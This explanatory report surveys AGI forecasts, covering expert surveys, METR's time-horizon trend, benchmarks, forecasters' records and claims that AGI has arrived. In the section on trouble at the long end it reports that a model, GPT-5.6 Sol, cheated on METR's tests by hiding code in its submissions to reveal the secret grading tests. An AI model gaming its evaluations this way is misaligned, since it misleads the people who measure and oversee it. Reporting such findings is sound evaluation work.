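The HLMI forecast hardly changed between the 2016 survey, when it was 2061, and the 2022 survey, when it was 37 years away, or 2059. (Some accounts say 2060 because of rounding.) GPT-3 came out between the two surveys and seems to have had little effect on the group forecast. The date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, and was 2042 by December 2024.

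Portfolio correctly describes this as a fall in the expected wait from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved 19 years earlier, mostly between the summer of 2022 and October 2023.

Some of the 2023 jump could come from a change in the sample. AI Impacts had previously invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, but in 2023 it expanded to six venues, including some that cover AI more broadly. Answers about extinction risk were similar before and after the expansion, which is some evidence that the new sample didn't change the results much, but it could still have affected timelines.

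AI Impacts also draws up a new list of authors for each round, so its series can't show how many individuals changed their minds. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does follow the same people. It twice asked panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Over nine months in 2025 and 2026, 15% of them raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and 74% stayed within one level. The experts' average rose by only 0.2. LEAP asked a different question from AI Impacts and covered a shorter period, but its results suggest that a group's average can change little even when many of its members change their forecasts in opposite directions.

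The FAOL forecasts followed a less steady path. In 2016, the combined forecast was about 120 years away, or roughly 2136. It moved later in the 2022 survey, to 2164, then earlier in the next two, to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in the newest round. Because of the delay between 2016 and 2022, these forecasts don't show researchers steadily coming to expect AGI sooner.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

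If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, because an occupation is made of tasks. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents have always put FAOL much later, although the gap has narrowed from 105 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts still can't fully explain the gap.

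The order of the questions may be part of the reason. People in the FAOL group considered specific occupations, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated, before they answered about all occupations. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". If so, the FAOL answers may be more carefully considered, but their dates may also be too late, because people can focus too much on a vivid example.

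The choice of question changes the forecast dates more than eight years of AI progress did. In the newest round, respondents gave machines an even chance of surpassing people by 2042 or by 2098, depending on the question. Adamczewski found that reports of the 2023 survey mostly gave the HLMI figure, even though AI Impacts had presented the two equally, so the public has mostly seen the earlier dates.

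His own 50% date for that survey, 2073, comes from merging the two questions. The original method keeps them apart and gives very different dates:

- HLMI has a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110.
- FAOL has a 20% chance by 2051, 50% by 2110 and 80% by 2843. (The published 50% date was 2116.)

The year 2843 comes from a formula that extended a few people's very long timelines into the distant future. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with a more flexible kind that doesn't fit everyone's answers to one mathematical shape. His estimate of 2073 is a useful middle figure, but it gives the two questions equal weight, which is debatable. Someone who thinks respondents misunderstood one of the questions would do better to drop that question than to average the two.

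### The people who didn't answer

The response rate has fallen with each AI Impacts round, from about 21% to 10%. In the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never open the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the project's questions about extinction and its connections to effective altruism, a movement increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

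Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents receive $50. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, which means few people can have quit because they objected to the content. An analysis of 199 surveys found a typical response rate of 26%, but predicted only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A 2025 survey of over 4,000 AI researchers had a response rate of 4%.

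Her best evidence is that people who said they had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance, 5%, of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else. AI safety enthusiasts therefore did not produce that figure.

There is less evidence about timelines, and it is mixed. In 2023, people who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who responded expected HLMI earlier than other respondents did. In 2016, respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74. Correcting for the lower response rate would make the group forecast somewhat earlier. On the other hand, a researcher who thinks AGI is nonsense may delete an email about the future of AI, and comparing respondents by country or gender wouldn't reveal this. In 2024, AI Impacts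 offered non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined, but only 12 people used it.

AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and the companies building the most advanced systems now publish less at the venues it uses. It believes that their researchers are probably also under-represented. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives some idea of how this might affect the results. It reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. All agreed that AI might come to improve itself, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this would lead to explosive growth.

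Surveying more company researchers would therefore probably make the predicted dates earlier, but not necessarily more accurate, because these researchers have some of the same inside knowledge and the same financial interest as company leaders.

### LEAP and two polls about methods

LEAP avoids some of these problems by recruiting a standing panel from several fields. In April and May 2026, its experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. This is eight years later than the newest HLMI date, even though LEAP's survey took place 16 months afterwards and its definition leaves out physical work, which should make AGI easier to reach. One possible reason is that LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may be more cautious than machine-learning authors. Another is that LEAP reports the median of the experts' answers, whereas averaging curves can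 produce a much earlier date, as the example of Ana, Ben and Cara shows.

LEAP's wording can also make its date later, because the survey asks when more than half of its panellists will agree that AGI exists. If a company builds AGI in 2045 but it takes until 2050 for more than half of the panel to agree, the correct answer is 2050.

The wording of a different LEAP question, about how fast AI will progress by 2030, is disputed. The panel's launch post, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes prize-worthy novels, and a 28% chance of slow progress. A commenter objected that panellists had not given probabilities, but had estimated what percentage of the panel would later pick each scenario as the best match for what happened. Someone certain that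 progress will be moderate, but who expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23% while giving rapid progress no chance. The commenter has a good point, but it doesn't apply to LEAP's median for AGI, because the panel did give probabilities for that question.

For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, the AAAI asked about methods instead of dates. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is strong evidence of doubt about present methods, at least among those who responded, but it doesn't show that they thought AGI impossible or even distant. Some respondents might also have taken "current AI approaches" to mean only larger models with more text, while others might have included new ways of training models to reason.

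The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. As Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports, it defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. The answers were strikingly early:

- 22.3% said that AGI already exists.
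- 24.3% expected it within two years.
- 19.4% expected it in three to five years.
- 3.9%, or four people, said that nobody can build it.

In the same poll, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% were confident that current methods are enough. Since 66% thought that AGI exists or will arrive within five years, at least 18% must think both this and that it needs a breakthrough. Some of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened.

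The twenty-year gap between these dates and LEAP's does not show that experts came to expect AGI that much sooner over the summer. Cybernews set an easier standard, with no requirement on cost or on how many occupations a system must master. Respondents needed only to have published or contributed to a paper on AI, and preprints (papers released before peer review) counted. Even if the 103 respondents were a random sample, the share of such researchers who would say that AGI exists could easily be anywhere from 14% to 30%.

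### Is there a near-consensus on 2035?

None of the large surveys supports the claim, sometimes made, that there is now a near-consensus among experts that AGI will arrive by about 2035. The newest AI Impacts forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) doesn't reach 50% until 2042, and its forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) reaches it only in 2098. LEAP's median forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so their implied chance by 2035 must be lower.

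The claim has more support outside these surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power have central estimates in the 2030s. But a market price reflects the bets of those who choose to trade, and a model's result depends on its assumptions, so neither can show what most experts believe. Leaders of AI companies often give even earlier dates, but they are a small group with an obvious interest in the answer.

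The Cybernews poll comes closest to a consensus, with two-thirds of respondents saying that AGI is here or will be by 2031. But almost a quarter said that AGI already exists, while a third expected a longer wait, ruled it out or gave no date. A median also doesn't show how much people agree with each other. Many respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave automation by 2048 almost no chance, and as many thought it likely. A group that divided could have a median of 2035 even if hardly anyone in it expected AGI that year.

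## Forecasts from measured trends, and their record

Survey respondents rarely explain how they arrive at a year. Other forecasters extend a measured trend in what AI systems can do, so readers can check each step. They usually use METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

### How METR measures a time horizon

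METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). By January 2026 it was using 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR describes the method on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR estimates the length of the remaining tasks.
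2. An AI system attempts each task six times, and software scores the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the system's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quoted METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a k of about 0.81. GPT-5's predicted success rate is then 94% on five-minute tasks, 39% on four-hour tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks.

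A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026 METR changed its set of tasks and re-estimated its results, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214. The first five rows below come from that revision, which METR (2026) calls Time Horizon 1.1:

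| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

### Extending the trend to a month of work

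METR has published several doubling times, depending on which models it includes. The horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole period since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023, and every 88.6 days since 2024. A full-time month is about 167 working hours, and the calculation from Claude Opus 4.5 goes like this:

1. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025.
2. A work month is 10,020 minutes, or 31.3 times as long.
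3. Five doublings multiply a number by 32, so the horizon has to double about five times (log₂ 31.3 = 4.97).
4. Multiply 4.97 by the doubling time.

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Days from November 2025 | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 440 | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 650 | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 976 | July 2028 |

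The projected dates depend more on the doubling time than on the starting point. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its analysis, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the revised horizon for Opus 4.5 as about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Starting from 4.9 hours delays the dates by less than a month. Starting from either end of the interval moves them by about one doubling time, or three to six months. Switching between the fastest and slowest trends moves them by almost a year and a half.

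Nobody knows which period is the best guide to future progress. The trend since 2024 relies on fewer models and could be a temporary burst, while the trend since 2019 includes GPT-2, which barely resembles current systems. METR's new tasks also lowered its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, even though the technology had not changed. Mythos Preview is some evidence for the fastest trend. An increase in the time horizon from 5.3 hours to 16 in about 134 days means a doubling every 85 days, though both horizons are uncertain.

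### Why a month-long horizon would not be AGI

A system with a 167-hour horizon would not necessarily meet any of the main definitions of AGI. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of economically valuable work. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. The contractors start each task with little background, like a new employee, so someone who already knew the project might finish a "month-long" task much sooner.

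Gary Marcus also objects to the 50% standard in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that reliability is the main problem with generative AI and that a graph of 50% success doesn't address it. Raising the standard from 50% to 80% success cut Mythos Preview's horizon from at least 16 hours to 3 hours and 6 minutes.

However, METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so the stricter standard mainly delays the dates. The 80% horizon must double 5.75 times to grow from 3.1 hours to 167. Counting from April 2026, the fastest and slowest trends reach 80% success on month-long tasks in August 2027 and May 2029, less than a year after the dates for 50%. Marcus's objection is harder to answer at 99% reliability, which unsupervised work may need. METR expects a similar trend at that level but hasn't measured it, because that would take many more tasks and a few faulty ones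 could distort the result.

### Trouble at the long end

METR's January set had 31 tasks that it thought would take people eight hours or more, but it had human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little basis for setting an upper limit on the model's ability. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

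Cheating made the next measurement even less reliable. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested on its standard set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests that would grade it. The time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR does not consider any of these figures reliable.

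METR's trend is more robust than its individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR overstated the length of every task by 50%, for example, every model's horizon would be overstated by 50%, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. METR may have introduced one by giving harder tasks to stronger contractors, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

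METR released a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence from METR's evaluations of public models and warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse when they had to use judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

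### How quickly other tests ran out

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can keep rising after any one of them becomes too easy. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Together, these figures imply that the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, almost exactly the rate METR has measured since 2023. The two estimates are only partly independent, because the rule of thumb is based on models that METR had measured.

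AI systems solved nearly all of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, much sooner than forecasters expected. On its hardest tier, the best system solved about 5% of the problems in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores aren't exactly comparable because Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and removed some problems.

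AI systems took about five years to do well on François Chollet's original ARC puzzles. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026, when the best system scored 0.5%. By September the best score was 62.7% on the standard set-up of its publisher, the ARC Prize Foundation. Designers can still make tests that current systems fail, but new systems now do well on them within months instead of years.

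Software can grade most of these tests, but *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used human judges. The team at MIT FutureTech gave AI models more than 6,000 text-based tasks, taken from a US government list of what each occupation involves, and had experienced workers rate the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant the answer was good enough to use without edits. Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. If the trend continues, success rates across tasks of different lengths will reach 88% to 97% by 2030.

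In this study, making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only about seven percentage points. That makes a time horizon misleading. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is even faster than METR's fastest figure. A rough version of the calculation shows why:

1. Convert each success rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The rise from 60% to 70% adds 0.44.
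2. Making a task ten times longer subtracts 0.27.
3. So the improvement makes up for 0.44 / 0.27 = 1.64 tenfold increases in length, or a factor of about 43.
4. That is 5.4 doublings in 15 months, or one every 2.8 months.

A manager would notice only that ten more answers in every hundred were usable. Mertens and colleagues tested only tasks where GPT-4 judged that a language model could save time. Workers rated just 27% of the answers as better than an average worker's. Mertens and colleagues treat their 2030 projection as an upper bound because progress may slow.

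### Forecasts that moved in both directions

The AI Futures Project relies heavily on METR's data. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. The project later pushed its dates back, and its forecast of superintelligence in 2034 reportedly dates from January 2026. People were still repeating that forecast in October 2026, although the project had moved its dates earlier again that April, when it assumed that time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months.

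These reversals are reasonable because the measurement is noisy. Five doublings take 15 months at one rate and 32 months at another, so a few new results can move a forecast by a year or more. But people who quote the project need to say which version they mean.

Forecasts on the prediction platform Metaculus have also moved both earlier and later. Sarma and colleagues report that its AGI forecasts fell from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, or roughly 2030. In July 2026 the median forecast for the stricter of its two main questions was October 2032, so it had moved later during a period of fast progress. That question requires one system to pass several specific tests, including assembling a model car, and better software won't necessarily make a robot that can do this arrive much sooner.

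LEAP's experts seem to distrust METR's trend or expect it to slow. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. When the survey began, the best AI had an 80% success rate on tasks that take people 1.5 hours. Reaching eight hours takes 2.4 doublings, which even the slowest of METR's three trends would complete in August 2027.

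### Benchmarks and everyday work

Some critics think the trend shouldn't be extended to real jobs at all. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are contrived and that its human times come from a small, biased sample. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence on whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. ErnestScribbler's results suggest that his objection to the sample matters less for the doubling time. His objection that the tasks are contrived is stronger, because a stable trend on artificial tasks may not carry over to other work.

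Ramez Naam compared the benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. He estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for faulty tools and impossible requests. The Epoch Capabilities Index implies an 80% horizon 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

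Part of this gap comes from whose working time is used to measure task length. METR has estimated that an expert who knows the subject well might be up to ten times as fast as its contractors. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if the length of everyday tasks that AI can complete were growing at any of METR's three rates, it would reach today's benchmark figure in 15 to 33 months.

More importantly, Naam claims that everyday performance at OpenAI improved much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. If that continues, the gap will widen and the time horizon will become a poor guide to when AI can replace workers. But five months at one company is a short record, and employees may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

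### Whether AI research speeds itself up

People who accept the same trend still disagree about whether progress will become faster than the trend predicts. It could, because AI systems could help researchers build better systems, which would help even more. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain the dispute in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* using a number r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

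Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that doubling their efficiency doubles the research workforce. If r is 1.5, doubling the total effort multiplies the workforce by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and progress speeds up. If r is 0.8, the same doubling multiplies the workforce by only about 1.7, and progress slows. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation.

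That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that there is no other bottleneck. Researchers need computing power for experiments, training a large model can take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues consider all of these and find the evidence mixed. They also think automation has not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion.

METR studied Anthropic from the inside and reported in November 2026 that AI progress there was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the confidence interval as 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought that AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other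 inputs. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic had METR remove some of the most important evidence from the public version.

AI agents have done less well in tests of complete research projects. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use per question, plus computing power for experiments, and the papers' original authors then reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. When automated reviewers criticised a study's design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of designing a better study. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent.

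Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew AI had written them, and newer models have come out since. But the weakness in judgement resembles what METR found when it asked models to design evaluations.

METR also compared how much people and AI agents must spend to speed up the training of a small language model by the same amount. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the best of six models gained about 1.5% on a budget of up to $10,000, so AI was cheaper than people only for small improvements.

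AI can speed up a company's research without being able to do a whole project. Suppose engineering takes 60% of a project's time and choosing what to do takes the other 40%. If AI makes the engineering six times as fast, the project takes 40% + 10% = 50% of the original time, so research goes twice as fast. Even instant engineering would make research only 2.5 times as fast. To speed up research much more, AI would have to get better at choosing questions and recognising dead ends.

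### How the forecasters have done so far

The broadest recent comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had done better but were still too cautious, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

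| Forecast | Prediction | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Todd, FrontierMath score by end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score by end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| LEAP experts, 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Superforecasters, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
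| Most forecasters, share of work tasks done with AI help by end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| AI researchers, year AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | Claimed in September 2026, not yet confirmed |

Only the question about work tasks had reached its deadline. Todd scored the others early, which is part of why they make cautious forecasters look bad. A best score can't go down, so a forecast can be proved too low at any time but can't be proved too high until the deadline. For example, Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. Scoring the forecasts in January would still show the huge errors on mathematics and programming, but the general pattern might look more balanced.

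Several of the questions also measure much the same thing. If new training methods make AI better at problems with checkable answers, forecasters who did not expect this will be wrong about all three of FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast a pace between that and the older, slower trend. He also misread low scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial but represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, also underestimated progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that the software forecasts for 2026 she had made on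 14 January seemed much too conservative weeks later.

Todd suggests assuming that what company leaders expect in six months will take six to 18 months. Stretching the forecasts of those who expect AGI in one to four years by the same factor gives a range of one to 12 years. But this correction is based on 18 months of product and benchmark forecasts, and it may not work for AGI, which is harder to define and may need abilities that benchmarks don't measure.

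*AI 2027* has a mixed record. Its curve reached an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, but the best measured result in April 2026 was 1.5 hours. It also forecast a score of 85% by the middle of 2025 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best that August was 75%. It underestimated revenue, forecasting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Mowshowitz thinks METR's study of Anthropic shows that the acceleration of AI research is several months ahead of the scenario.

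The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. After 18 months, that would put the world about two to five months behind the scenario. That accuracy is impressive for such a detailed story, and Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. But the project was assessing its own scenario, and the boldest claims in it are about 2027.

Short-term forecasting records also don't show whose AGI date is most accurate. Todd found that superforecasters had been more cautious than experts about recent progress, yet LEAP's superforecasters give slightly earlier dates than experts do for AGI and for eight-hour tasks. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and the few benchmark questions only partly address it.

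### Company interests and investment

AI companies control much of the evidence that forecasters need, and they benefit if investors expect fast progress. METR gets most of its money from private philanthropies, but the major AI companies give it free computing credits, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* They also control access to unreleased models. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit, though METR approved the final text.

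These arrangements don't show that the results are wrong. METR published the finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model, even though it reflected badly on OpenAI. The greater risk is that a company can choose which models outsiders test and which findings stay secret, which leaves forecasters unable to account for the missing evidence.

Other forecasters have interests too. Mertens and colleagues received funding from Open Philanthropy and an unnamed technology company. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, along with academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Critics who have publicly predicted slow progress have reputations to protect. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that other researchers test influential models.

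Forecasts may also affect the trends they predict. Investors follow METR's chart closely, and AI companies compete for the longest time horizon. If a rising curve leads investors to pay for more chips, the extra computing power can help keep it rising. Similarly, Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, held partly because chip makers used it to plan their research. Nobody has measured how large this effect is for AI, and the companies' fast-growing revenue would attract investment even without METR's chart.

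Conversely, a few disappointing results might make investors more cautious, and progress could then slow for lack of money even if the methods still worked. Anyone who extends the current trend to 2028 is therefore also assuming that investors will keep paying for it.

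## Claims that AGI has been reached, and superintelligence as a goal

Researchers have argued in print since 2023 that AGI already exists, and 22.3% of respondents to the Cybernews poll of October 2026 agreed. Most of those who argue this use definitions that are easier to meet than the ones in the large surveys.

### Researchers who said AGI had arrived

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", about their experiments with an early version of GPT-4. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 psychologists. It covers the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, understand complex ideas, learn quickly and learn from experience. For AGI, they required these abilities to be at or above human level.

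"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers, tested GPT-4 on odd questions it was unlikely to have memorised, such as how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs on the book in three rows of three and resting the laptop on top. The paper concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. But the paper's own definition included planning and learning from experience, and GPT-4 planned badly and could not learn from experience after its training ended. Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiments because that version of the model was not public.

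Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, went further that October in an essay titled "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". They considered breadth more important than quality. The chatbots of 2023 could discuss almost any topic, attempt many kinds of task, work in many languages, handle images as well as text, and follow instructions for new tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared them to ENIAC, the general-purpose computer of 1945, which was slow but could be programmed for almost any calculation. A month later, Morris and colleagues rated the same generation of chatbots as "Emerging AGI". The two groups had much the same view of the technology and differed mainly on whether to call it AGI without a qualifier.

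The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen made a fuller case in *Nature* in 2026, together with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. People count as generally intelligent, although nobody is perfect or good at everything.
2. So AGI shouldn't have to be perfect, do everything, think the way people do, or surpass the best of them.
3. We judge that other people are intelligent from what they say and do.
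4. Language models now solve very hard mathematics problems and hold convincing conversations. In one version of Turing's imitation game, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.
5. The best explanation is that the models are generally intelligent too.

The argument's weak point is its comparison with how we judge other people. Human abilities tend to occur together, so we can safely assume that someone who solves olympiad problems can also remember this morning's meeting. A language model can excel in one area and do poorly in another, so a brilliant result tells us much less about its other abilities.

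Gary Marcus and two colleagues made a related objection in a reply to *Nature*. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus complains that such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and news outlets disagreed about whether it had announced AGI. TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that Brockman, now OpenAI's president, had told journalists that Astra qualified. Android Authority reported that OpenAI wasn't officially calling Astra AGI. Brockman's remarks at the press briefing included these:

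- "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era," as Gizmodo quotes him from *Wired*.
- On when people will later say that AGI arrived, "I think it might be about this model," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).
- If someone wants to call Astra the first AGI, "I think it's reasonable," as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports.
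- His personal view is that "we're there", in Android Authority's account.

A journalist also asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses "AGI" only in benchmark names. So although Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believed AGI had arrived, the company did not claim that it had.

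In an interview before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman was less definite about which model would reach AGI. He said it might be the previous model, Astra or the next one, but that "somewhere in there, I think we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold".

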